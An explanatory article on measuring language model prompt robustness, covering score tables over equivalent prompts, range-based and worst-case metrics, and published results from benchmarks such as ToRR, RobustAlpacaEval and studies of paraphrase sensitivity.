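# Measuring language model robustness by how scores vary across equivalent prompts

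## One question, many equivalent prompts: the table of scores behind every measure

Prompt robustness is the degree to which a language model answers equally well when the same request is worded or laid out differently. To measure it, researchers give the model several equivalent prompts for each test question, grade every answer, and calculate how far apart the grades for the same question are.

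Most published test results include no such measurement. They come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with reference answers. Each question, together with its reference answer, is called an *example*. The evaluator writes a template, which is text with gaps for the question and any answer options, and often puts a few solved questions in front of it. For each example, a script fills the gaps, sends the finished prompt to the model, finds the answer in the reply and compares it with the reference to produce a *score* between 0 and 1. In a multiple-choice test, the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the model has to write a sentence or a summary, the score is usually a fraction calculated from how much the reply overlaps with the reference text. The average score over all examples is the accuracy that appears on a leaderboard, so 700 right answers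 to 1,000 questions give an accuracy of 0.70.

All of this happens under a single prompt template. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, is a typical case. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) used the same wording for every model except Claude, placed the same five solved questions per subject before each test question, and had the model write out the letter of its answer. (HELM is CRFM's evaluation framework.) This makes the models comparable under that wording, but it doesn't show what their scores would have been under another, equally sensible one.

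Evaluators differ on such details. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face, which ran that public ranking of models, compared three programs for running the same MMLU questions. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, changed small details such as the order of the answer options or the method of reading off the model's choice, and saw rankings shift by up to eight places. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and ran 20 models on them, for a total of 6.5 million instances. The models' accuracies and their order both depended heavily on the wording, and Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that evaluators should measure over many wordings.

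### What makes two prompts equivalent

A *prompt configuration* is one complete way of presenting an example to the model, including its wording, format, layout and any solved questions in front. Two configurations of the same example are *equivalent prompts* when they ask for the same thing and have the same correct answer. Here is one question in three configurations:

1. Which river flows through Vienna? A. Rhine B. Danube C. Elbe. Reply with one letter.
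2. Pick the right option. The city of Vienna lies on this river: (i) Rhine; (ii) Danube; (iii) Elbe.
3. Which river flows through Vienna? A. Elbe | B. Rhine | C. Danube. Reply with one letter.

Version 2 rewords the question and labels the options differently. Version 3 keeps the wording of version 1 but changes the order of the options and the marks between them. The correct answer is always the Danube, but its letter changes from B to C, so the grading script has to track the river rather than the letter.

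Researchers define equivalence slightly differently. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), a rewrite must keep the original's intent and constraints, without adding or dropping a requirement. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a change if the expected answer stays the same and no information the model needs is lost. The second rule allows more rewrites. For example, "Which river flows through Vienna and Budapest?" still has the Danube as its answer and omits nothing necessary, but it now contains an extra clue.

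An unchanged topic is not enough under either rule. HellaSwag is a benchmark in which the model picks the best ending for a passage, and one of the ready-made templates for it asks for the topic of the passage instead. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, required every template to keep the dataset's type of task and threw this one out. The models in the thesis had practised topic classification in training, and HellaSwag was there to test them on tasks they had not seen. (Checking a large set of rewrites for equivalence takes human annotators or a second model, and some errors get through.)

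### The kinds of configuration in use

The most obvious change is to paraphrase. Some researchers reword only the instruction around the question, while others reword the question itself. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions with the help of a language model and discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original.

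Format covers the parts of a prompt that a human reader hardly notices, such as the labels on the answer options and the separators between them. Option order is separate, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. Demonstrations are solved questions placed before the real one, and both their number and the choice of questions can vary. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) combined all of these for multiple-choice questions: 13 phrasings of the instruction, 6 label styles, 7 separators, 6 option orders, and either no demonstrations or five. This gives 6,552 possible configurations of each example.

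Prompts that ask about a table can also vary in the table's layout. A row can appear as `Vienna, Danube` or as `{"City": "Vienna", "River": "Danube"}`, and the rows can come in any order. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark on such changes in *The Mighty ToRR*.

Romanou and colleagues went further from clean text, using not only paraphrases but also typos, split and merged words, added personas, and "padding", which means runs of spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt. For each kind of change, they subtracted the accuracy under the most harmful variant from the accuracy on the unchanged prompt, then averaged the loss over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 percentage points to paraphrases and 6.5 to typos and other word-level changes. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, lost nothing to paraphrases and 21.6 points to padding.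 Both models would look almost perfectly robust if tested only on paraphrases, so it is worth checking which configurations any robustness score is based on.

The paraphrases may also have been too easy. GPT-4o wrote them, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's rewrite may tidy up a question and make it easier to answer. Either way, two robustness scores are comparable only if they come from the same or very similar sets of configurations.

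### Examples as rows, configurations as columns

Once a model has answered every example under every configuration, the scores form a table. Each row is an example, each column is a configuration, and the cell $s_{ij}$ holds the score of the model's answer to example $i$ under configuration $j$. Each model has its own table. An ordinary benchmark run fills in one column of it. (Some papers write the table the other way round, with prompts as rows; nothing depends on this.)

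The following table is small enough to check by hand. It has four questions, five equivalent prompts and right-or-wrong scores.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Q3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Q4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Column accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

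With $N$ examples and $K$ configurations, *mean accuracy* is the average of all the cells:

$$\text{mean accuracy} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{ij}$$

Here 11 of the 20 cells hold a 1, so the mean score is 0.55. An evaluator who used only one prompt would have reported 0.75 with prompt 4 or 0.5 with any other.

The model solves Q1 under every prompt and Q4 under none. Habba and colleagues found both cases in real data, with some examples that a model got right under every configuration they tried and others that it got wrong under every one. The prompt makes a difference for Q2 and Q3. The model fails Q2 under one of the five prompts and solves Q3 under two.

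Columns are meaningful only when the same configuration, such as a template or an option format, applies to every example. Faghih and colleagues wrote separate paraphrases for each question, and different questions can have different numbers of them. The second paraphrase of one question has no connection to the second paraphrase of another, so an accuracy for "column 2" would mean very little, although the rows are still meaningful.

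A full table also takes $N \times K$ answers from the model, where a normal run takes $N$. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) fill in a small share of the cells and estimate the rest. In their statistical model, the probability of a right answer depends on a quality score for the prompt minus a difficulty score for the question. For MMLU, this recovered the spread of accuracies over 100 templates with about as many answers as two normal runs take.

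The saving depends on the statistical model's assumption that if one prompt is better than another, it is better for every question. In the small table, the language model answers Q2 correctly and Q3 incorrectly with prompt 1, and the reverse with prompt 2. Under the assumption, such a pattern can only be due to chance. This does little harm to estimates of column accuracies, which Maia Polo and colleagues wanted, but it would be a poor basis for studying single rows.

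### Neighbouring questions that the table does not answer

The researchers choose the columns before seeing the model's results. In an adversarial attack, someone searches for an input that makes the model fail, adapting each attempt to the model's last reply. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the HELM framework, treats the two as separate measurements. Its robustness score takes a model's worst result over a set of ready-made changes to each example, and it leaves out attacks because approximating the worst possible input would take too many queries. A row full of 1s therefore shows that the model succeeded on the listed wordings, but an attacker might still find one that makes it fail.

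The same paper also tests changes that alter the correct answer. Replacing Vienna with Paris in the river question, for example, would change the correct answer to the Seine. Such a test can show whether a model responds to the detail that matters, but the two questions belong in different rows because they have different reference answers.

Performance on new kinds of question is also separate from variation across equivalent prompts, and Sadrieh's experiments involve both. The models train on 48 datasets and are then tested on 11 others, whose tasks (common-sense reasoning, for instance) do not occur in the training data. Each of the 11 comes in several templates. Accuracy on these datasets indicates how well the models generalize to unfamiliar tasks, while variation within each row indicates how much the template matters. A model can do badly without its scores varying at all, as in Q4,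 where it fails on every prompt.

### Rows first or columns first

Reducing the table to a single measure of variation requires choosing whether to start with the columns or the rows. Starting with the columns means averaging each one into an accuracy for that prompt, then comparing the accuracies. Maia Polo and colleagues do this and report quantiles, using the median prompt for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer might achieve, and the 5th for what a user with no such skill might get. Starting with the rows means measuring how much the scores vary within each example, then averaging the result over the examples. Sadrieh describes this as "reversing the order of aggregation" and calls the two results global and local variance, respectively.

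The order does not affect mean accuracy, which is 0.55 either way in the small table, but it can make a large difference to variation. Prompts 1 and 2 both have an accuracy of 0.5, so their column averages are the same, yet the model's result changes on two of the four questions because the changes cancel out in the average. Faghih and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. Paraphrasing typically moved overall accuracy by 0 to 5 percentage points, while for some models up to 23% of the questions in a benchmark changed between right and wrong. The columns are a reasonable starting point for choosing a template for a whole dataset, but the rows matter more for a user with one question and one way of putting it.

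Researchers commonly reduce each row to a single number in one of three ways, then average that number over all the examples. The per-example range is the highest score in the row minus the lowest. The worst-case score is the lowest score in the row. The per-example variance is the average squared distance of the row's scores from their mean, so it depends on how many prompts disagree as well as whether any do.

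## The per-example score range

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues based a robustness score on the per-example range for ToRR (Table Reasoning and Robustness), their benchmark of questions about tables. They publish the robustness score next to a performance score for every model they tested.

### How to calculate the two ToRR scores

The performance score $P$ is mean accuracy, with every dataset counting equally:

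$$P = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(\frac{1}{N_d K}\sum_{i=1}^{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{ij}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the number of datasets, $N_d$ is the number of examples in dataset $d$, and $K$ and $s_{ij}$ mean the same as before.

The robustness score $R$ has the range of each row in place of its average, and subtracts the final result from one:

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{i=1}^{N_d}\left(\max_{j} s_{ij} - \min_{j} s_{ij}\right)\right)$$

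For the small table of four questions and five prompts, the calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the lowest score from the highest for each example. The ranges of Q1 to Q4 are 0, 1, 1 and 0.
2. Average the ranges within the dataset, which gives 2/4 = 0.5.
3. Average over the datasets. There is only one here, so the result is still 0.5.
4. Subtract this from one, which gives $R$ = 0.5.

The last step makes a higher number better. If no example's score ever moved, $R$ would be 1.

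Q2 and Q3 have the same range, although the model fails Q2 under one prompt and Q3 under three. With right-or-wrong scores, one stray failure among 35 configurations counts as much as an even split. (For the same reason, the range can only stay the same or grow as an evaluator adds prompts.)

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues introduce $R$ by writing that a robust model should have "a low variance over the example performance scores", but then define it by the range. They don't explain why in the main text or the appendices. Perhaps they meant "variance" in its everyday sense. The range has a practical advantage because right-or-wrong scores can use its whole scale from 0 to 1, whereas their variance never exceeds 0.25.

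### Ten datasets in 35 table layouts

ToRR takes its questions from ten existing datasets. In some, the model has to find a fact in a Wikipedia table or do a calculation on a company's accounts. In TabFact, it has to decide whether a table supports a statement. In SciGen and NumericNLG, it has to write a description of a table from a scientific paper. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues drew 100 examples from each dataset, except for the fact-checking part of TableBench, which had only 79.

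The instructions stay the same, and only the table changes. It comes in seven text formats, including HTML, CSV, JSON and Markdown. The simplest runs all the cells together, so a table of cities and rivers might read `City River Vienna Danube Paris Seine`. Each format appears once with the original table and once with each of four structural changes: reordered rows, reordered columns, transposed rows and columns, or added empty rows. That makes 7 + 7 × 4 = 35 configurations. Testing 14 models on 979 examples in every configuration produces about 480,000 answers.

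Two further choices keep other sources of variation out of the range. Each prompt contains five solved questions (one for WikiTQ, whose tables are long), which stay the same when the table format changes. The models also use greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next piece of text. If they chose partly at random, the same prompt could produce both a good answer and a bad one, and the range would include that difference as if the table's layout had caused it.

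### Results for 14 models

These are the published scores, in order of performance:

| Model | $P$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.58 |
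| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.53 |

The 0.48 for GPT-4o mini is probably a misprint. The model's scores on the ten datasets average 0.43, while every other model's average matches its published $P$.

All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how well current models read tables. The official leaderboard is unlikely to add newer models because it is part of HELM, which went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026 with no new evaluations planned, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*.

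An $R$ of 0.70 means that the best of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 35 answers to a question scored, on average, 0.30 higher than the worst. Seven of the ten datasets allow scores between right and wrong, so this gap could come from large differences on some questions or smaller differences on many. If all ten scored answers only as right or wrong, it would mean that the model got 30% of the questions right under some table layouts and wrong under others. An $R$ of 0.70 does not mean that 30% of the answers were different, or that the model was right 70% of the time.

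This is a large variation compared with a $P$ of 0.49. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so $1 - R$ is also the gap between the best-case score (each example's highest score, averaged) and the worst-case score (each example's lowest, averaged). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, these two scores are 0.30 apart and $P$ lies between them, so the worst-case score could be as low as 0.19 or the best-case score as high as 0.79, but not both.

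Models with a higher $P$ usually have a higher $R$ too, but not always. Llama 3.1 405B scores slightly higher than Qwen2 72B on performance (0.46 against 0.45) but lower on robustness (0.60 against 0.63). Ashury-Tahan and colleagues write that Qwen2 scores higher on both, but their performance figures for the separate datasets average 0.457 for Llama and 0.449 for Qwen2, so the text seems to be wrong and the table right. Some of Llama's lower robustness may come from the TableBench fact-checking questions, where its accuracy differed by 0.23 between its best and worst table formats, compared with 0.06 for Qwen2.

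A gap of 0.03 in $R$ is weak evidence on its own. Ranges lie between 0 and 1, so with 979 examples the standard error of $R$ can be as high as 0.016 for each model, and another draw of questions might reverse the order. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B provide stronger evidence. Mistral 7B, the smaller model, scores lower on performance (0.32 against 0.34) but 0.06 better on robustness.

### No table format was consistently best

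Ashury-Tahan and colleagues looked for a format that always produced the best answers, since users could then adopt it. They compared the seven formats on each example and counted how often each one beat the others. None came out ahead consistently across models and datasets. Even the format that runs all the cells together did not do dramatically worse.

Some models did slightly better with particular formats. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, did better with tables written as Python code for a data frame, while no format was clearly best for GPT-4o. The choice of format changed a model's overall performance by at most 0.06, and the four structural changes shifted it by about 0.03 on average, in either direction. These shifts are far smaller than the average per-example ranges of 0.30 to 0.52 because a layout that helps on one question often hurts on another.

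### Rankings from one configuration and from several

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested how much a benchmark's choice of a single table format affects how it ranks models. They drew 30 sets of configurations, ranked the models by performance under each set, and measured the agreement between the 30 rankings with Kendall's $W$.

To calculate $W$, add up the ranks that each model received and see how far these totals lie from their mean. Suppose two rankings put three models in the order A, B, C and a third puts them in the order A, C, B. The rank totals are 3, 7 and 8, with a mean of 6, and the squared distances from it add up to 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. Three identical rankings would give totals of 3, 6 and 9, and a sum of 18. $W$ is the ratio of the two sums, 14/18 or about 0.78. For $m$ rankings of $n$ models without ties, where $S$ is the sum of squared distances, the formula is

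$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

Identical rankings give a $W$ of 1, and 30 random ones would give about 0.03.

Agreement was generally low with one configuration per ranking. Going from one configuration to ten raised $W$ by more than 0.35 on average, mostly between roughly two and eight. The gain varied a good deal by dataset. With 11 configurations, $W$ rose from 0.35 to 0.93 on FinQA, the company-accounts dataset, but only from 0.29 to 0.54 on NumericNLG.

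Some of this rise comes from the method, because all the sets are drawn from the same 35 configurations. Two random sets of 11 typically share three or four configurations, and two sets of 35 would be identical. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge, because a flaw in a dataset could bias every ranking in the same direction.

Extra configurations can also replace extra questions. Rankings from 50 examples with two configurations each were about as consistent as rankings from 100 examples with one. Both take 100 answers per model, so they need about the same computation, but the first needs half as many questions with reference answers, which are often the main expense.

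All of this concerns rankings by $P$. It is a good reason to average performance over several layouts, but it does not show how stable a ranking by $R$ would be.

### When the metric leaves the range little room

A range of 0.10 probably doesn't mean the same thing in every ToRR dataset, although averaging over the datasets treats it as if it did. Six of the ten datasets use Rouge, which measures how much wording a reply shares with the reference text. Two good descriptions of the same table can have few words in common, so long replies rarely score near 1. On SciGen, the 14 models' average scores all lie between 0.09 and 0.16. On TabFact, by contrast, an answer is either right or wrong, so any change of outcome produces a range of 1.

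Suppose an evaluator adds a second dataset, of table descriptions, to the small table. A typical description scores between 0.11 and 0.19 depending on the prompt, so the average range is 0.08. The average over the two datasets is (0.5 + 0.08)/2 = 0.29. $R$ therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.71, even though the model is no steadier on the original questions and its descriptions may vary a lot in quality.

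The direct check would be to compare $R$ across the ten datasets, but Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report it only for the benchmark as a whole. (They have released the models' complete outputs, and Stanford CRFM (2025) hosts a results file for each dataset, so others could do the calculation.) They do report, for each model and dataset, the gap in average score between the best and the worst of the seven table formats. Averaged over the 14 models, the gaps are:

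| Dataset | Expected answer | Metric | Average score | Average gap between formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciGen | description | Rouge | 0.14 | 0.018 |
| TableBench, data analysis | finding, often a sentence | Rouge | 0.26 | 0.021 |
| QTSumm | paragraph | Rouge | 0.38 | 0.022 |
| NumericNLG | description | Rouge | 0.16 | 0.026 |
| WikiTQ | short answer | word overlap (F1) | 0.83 | 0.039 |
| FinQA | short program | program accuracy | 0.33 | 0.041 |
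| TURL | column type | exact match | 0.53 | 0.048 |
| TableBench, numerical | short answer | Rouge | 0.24 | 0.055 |
| TabFact | supported or refuted | accuracy | 0.73 | 0.056 |
| TableBench, fact checking | short answer | Rouge | 0.65 | 0.100 |

The four datasets with longer answers have the four smallest gaps. Rouge alone does not explain this, since two datasets near the bottom of the table also use it. When the reference is a single number or name, a reply usually either matches it or misses it, so Rouge behaves much like a right-or-wrong score.

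These gaps are between whole-dataset averages, in which opposite changes on individual examples cancel out. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also measured how far each structural change moved the score on individual examples, ignoring direction. The movements were again larger for question answering and fact checking than for writing about tables.

Models may be steadier when they describe a table than when they answer a question about it, but a metric that barely separates good descriptions from bad ones would produce the same pattern. There is some reason to suspect the metric. The SciGen paper found that none of the automatic metrics it tested agreed with human judgment, and *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025) describes similar shortcomings in two other text metrics, SacreBleu and BERT-score. In that study, grading by a language model gave more reliable results.

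The effect on $R$ could be sizeable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average range over the ten datasets is 0.30, so its ranges add up to 3.0. If the four datasets with longer answers had an average range of 0.10, the other six would have to average 0.43, and $R$ for those six alone would be 0.57, compared with 0.70 for all ten. Models tested on the same ten datasets are still broadly comparable, but an $R$ from ToRR should not be compared with one from a benchmark that has only right-or-wrong scores.

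## Worst-case scores: counting only what survives every wording

The range-based score $R$ treats a question the model always gets wrong the same as one it always gets right. In the small table, Q1 and Q4 both have a range of 0 and both raise $R$, although the model fails Q4 under all five prompts. A worst-case score separates them because it uses the lowest score in each row instead of the range.

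### Definitions and limits

As formulas, the *worst-case score* and the *best-case score* are:

$$\text{worst case} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{best case} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j} s_{ij}$$

For the small table of four questions and five prompts, this gives:

| | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
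| Q3 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Q4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

As in ToRR, the gap between the best-case and worst-case scores equals the average range $R$, here 0.5. Readers can therefore calculate $R$ from the two scores, but they can't recover either score from $R$ alone.

When answers are scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the lowest score in a row is 1 only if the model answers correctly under every prompt. The worst-case score is then the share of questions the model answers correctly under every prompt (one in four here), and the best-case score is the share it answers correctly under at least one (three in four).

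It is easy to confuse the worst-case score with the accuracy of the worst single prompt, which is the lowest column average. In the small table that accuracy is 0.5, twice the worst-case score. The worst-case score can never be the higher of the two. Take any prompt: on each example, the lowest score in the row is at most the score under that prompt, so the average of the lowest scores is at most that prompt's accuracy. This is true of every prompt, including the least accurate one. The two numbers are equal only when a single prompt produces the lowest score on every example. The same argument works in reverse for the best case, so the full order is

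$$\underset{0.25}{\text{worst case}} \le \underset{0.5}{\text{worst prompt}} \le \underset{0.55}{\text{mean}} \le \underset{0.75}{\text{best prompt}} \le \underset{0.75}{\text{best case}}$$

The last two coincide here because prompt 4 happens to solve every question that any prompt solves.

A published "worst" score can be either the lowest average for any single wording or a worst-case score, which counts only the items a model passes under every wording. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the first, which it calls "worst-form compliance". A worst-case score from the same answers would be equal or lower.

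### HELM and RobustAlpacaEval

Worst-case scoring of language models goes back at least to 2022, when *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* included it among HELM's standard metrics. In one illustrative set of results from that paper, exact-match accuracy is 0.571 and the robustness version of the same metric is 0.551. A reader would have concluded from these scores that wording hardly matters.

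Two years later, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, found much larger losses. Their benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, consists of requests like those people type into a chatbot. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people then checked and revised every one for meaning and fluency. Each request therefore has eleven equivalent prompts, including the original.

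Such requests have no single right answer, so the score is a win rate. GPT-4 Turbo answers the request too, and then, as judge, compares its own answer with the tested model's and estimates the probability that the tested model's is better. A score of 50 means that the two are on a par. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Original prompt | Worst case | Average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
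| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.23 | 9.38 | 29.18 | 54.86 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 29.57 | 8.73 | 31.04 | 62.38 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 27.48 | 4.83 | 23.97 | 52.05 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.61 | 5.42 | 19.52 | 43.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.56 | 4.22 | 21.82 | 45.26 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 17.46 | 5.44 | 19.96 | 39.88 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 16.32 | 4.42 | 15.27 | 36.60 |

Llama-2-70B-chat would have seemed slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo with the most favourable wording of every request, but would have lost more than nine times in ten with the least favourable. The models are all old now, but the table still shows that worst-case scores do little to separate models that are weak relative to the test. The averages range from 15 to 31, while the worst-case scores range only from 4 to 9. Weak models do badly on at least one wording of nearly every request, so their worst-case scores are all low.

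Cao and colleagues also asked whether some wordings are bad for every model, in which case a benchmark could use only those. The seven models almost never had the same worst prompt for a request. The three Llama models shared one on 2% of requests and the two Gemma models on 13%. Even these figures are close to chance. If each model's worst prompt were picked at random from the eleven, two models would share one 9% of the time and three models 0.8% of the time.

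The complete rankings of the eleven prompts agreed only a little better. Kendall's $W$ was 0.24 across all seven models, where unrelated rankings would average 0.14. For the two Gemma models it was 0.55, only slightly above the 0.5 that two unrelated rankings would average, though Cao and colleagues count it as strong agreement. Some prompts were probably harder across models, but the overlap was too small to predict one model's worst wording from another's.

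They also couldn't use the model itself to predict which wordings would work better. They tried the probability the model assigned to each prompt, and they trained a small network on the model's internal activity, which did about as well as chance. When they showed models the best and worst wordings and asked which would help them answer better, Llama-2-70B-chat picked the better one 59% of the time, and the three other models did so about 50% of the time.

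### All-correct and any-correct accuracy in 13 models

Faghih and colleagues report the fullest results for more recent models in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They kept only paraphrases that passed automatic checks of meaning and, as in the ToRR experiments, used deterministic decoding.

SimpleQA contains short questions about obscure facts, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite a popular misconception. A selection of the results, in percent:

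| Dataset | Model | Original wording | All correct | Average | Any correct | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 5.8 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4o | 56.6 | 40.2 | 55.8 | 72.2 | 11.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3 4B | 35.7 | 16.9 | 38.6 | 63.0 | 14.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 47.8 | 26.9 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 25.0 | 37.4 | 49.2 | 11.3 |
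| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 19.8 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 15.7 | 8.4 | 15.2 | 22.5 | 16.6 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 40.0 |

The worst-case score ("all correct") is the share of questions a model gets right under every wording, and the best-case score ("any correct") is the share it gets right under at least one. The score on the original wording is usually close to the average across wordings, but the worst-case score is much lower. GPT-4.1 gets 76.3% of the TruthfulQA questions right as originally worded, and 58.5% right under every wording.

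The flip rate is a milder measure than it may seem. It counts only the questions that a model got right in the original wording, and asks how often the most common verdict over all the wordings was something other than correct. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, that happened on 5.8% of them. But 58.5 is only 77% of 76.3, so on the other 23% of those questions GPT-4.1 failed under at least one paraphrase. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the flip rate is 32% and the share with at least one failure is 62%. (The 40% for Qwen2.5 7B means very little, because that model had only about five right answers to lose.)

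Qwen2.5 7B shows why the worst-case score can be more useful than the range. Its all-correct and any-correct shares on SimpleQA are 0.1% and 1.5%, which gives an $R$ of 0.99. GPT-4.1 has an $R$ of 0.76 on the same questions. By range alone, Qwen2.5 7B is far more robust, though it gets almost none of the answers right. The worst-case scores, 0.1% for Qwen2.5 7B and 25% for GPT-4.1, put the two in the order that most users would want.

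The ranking of two models can also depend on the score used. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o beats GPT-4.1 mini on average accuracy and any-correct accuracy but has a slightly lower all-correct share (7.6% versus 8.4%). With about 1,040 questions, this difference could easily be due to chance, so the example illustrates how a ranking can reverse without being evidence that it does.

The mathematics results are harder to use because the paper reports conflicting values. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it lists GPT-4.1's all-correct share as both 70.0% and 87.2% under the same definition. Both values are well below the model's 94.0% on the original wording, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The other models have similar conflicts on both mathematics datasets.

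### Comparing models over a fixed number of wordings

An all-correct share is hard to compare across studies or questions when the number of wordings varies, because a question with twelve paraphrases has more chances to reveal a failure than one with five. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) address this by considering what would happen if someone drew a fixed number of wordings at random.

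If a question has $m$ wordings and the model answers $c$ of them correctly, the chance that $k$ different wordings drawn at random all succeed is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ items from $m$. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

The averages of these chances over all the questions are called Reliable@k and Access@k.

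In the small table, with two wordings per draw, the model always solves Q1 under both wordings and never solves Q4. It solves Q2 under four of the five wordings, so it succeeds on both wordings in six of the ten possible pairs, a chance of 0.6. For Q3, it does so in only one pair of the ten, a chance of 0.1. Reliable@2 is therefore (1 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 0.425, and a similar calculation gives an Access@2 of 0.675. With one wording per draw, both scores equal the mean accuracy of 0.55. With all five, they become the worst-case and best-case scores, 0.25 and 0.75. The choice of $k$ sets how strict the test is, and using the same $k$ throughout lets questions with different numbers of paraphrases contribute on equal terms.

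Faghih and colleagues applied this to more than twenty models on six benchmarks, with $k$ = 5. In 53% of the 118 pairs of models whose mean accuracy over the wordings differed by at most 2 percentage points, one model led on Reliable@5 and the other on Access@5.

That figure overstates the disagreement. Reliable@2 and Access@2 always add up to twice the mean accuracy, as 0.425 and 0.675 add up to 1.1 in the small table. If two models have the same mean but differ on these scores, the one that leads on Reliable@2 must therefore trail on Access@2. With five wordings the rule is not exact, but a model that leads on one score still tends to trail on the other when the means are close, so the frequent reversals among near-ties are partly due to arithmetic. A more informative count is the number of pairs with gaps above 2 points in both directions. There were 11, and in 8 of these both gaps were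 statistically significant.

Some of those gaps are large enough to affect a choice of model. On BFCL, which tests whether models call software tools correctly, GPT-5.4-Mini and the very small Qwen3 1.7B had nearly equal mean accuracy. GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead when all five wordings had to succeed, and 6.8 points behind when only one had to. GPT-5.4-Mini is therefore the better choice for an unattended process, but Qwen3 1.7B might do for a user who can check the result and rephrase.

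The same study found that the all-correct share can fall much more than accuracy. When Qwen3 models reasoned at length before answering, their accuracy on MMLU fell by 3.0 points on average, and the share of questions they got right under every wording fell by 10.9 points. In the earlier study, however, reasoning raised Qwen3 32B's all-correct share on TruthfulQA from 44.1% to 69.8%. Those two percentages cover different sets of questions, because the graders reached a verdict on fewer questions when the model reasoned.

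### Results for newer models

Worst-case scores over reworded prompts are hard to find for the flagship models of late 2026. Two papers have figures for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in 2025.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, used 541 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. GPT-5 met the requirements of 95.9% of the requests in their original wording, and 90.4% when it also had to succeed on three rephrasings of each. The paper's headline figure is 78.4%, the share of requests for which GPT-5 succeeded on all ten versions. Six of those versions are not equivalent to the original because they add a distracting instruction or change the task (for example, from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words"), so the headline figure is a poor measure of the effect of wording alone.

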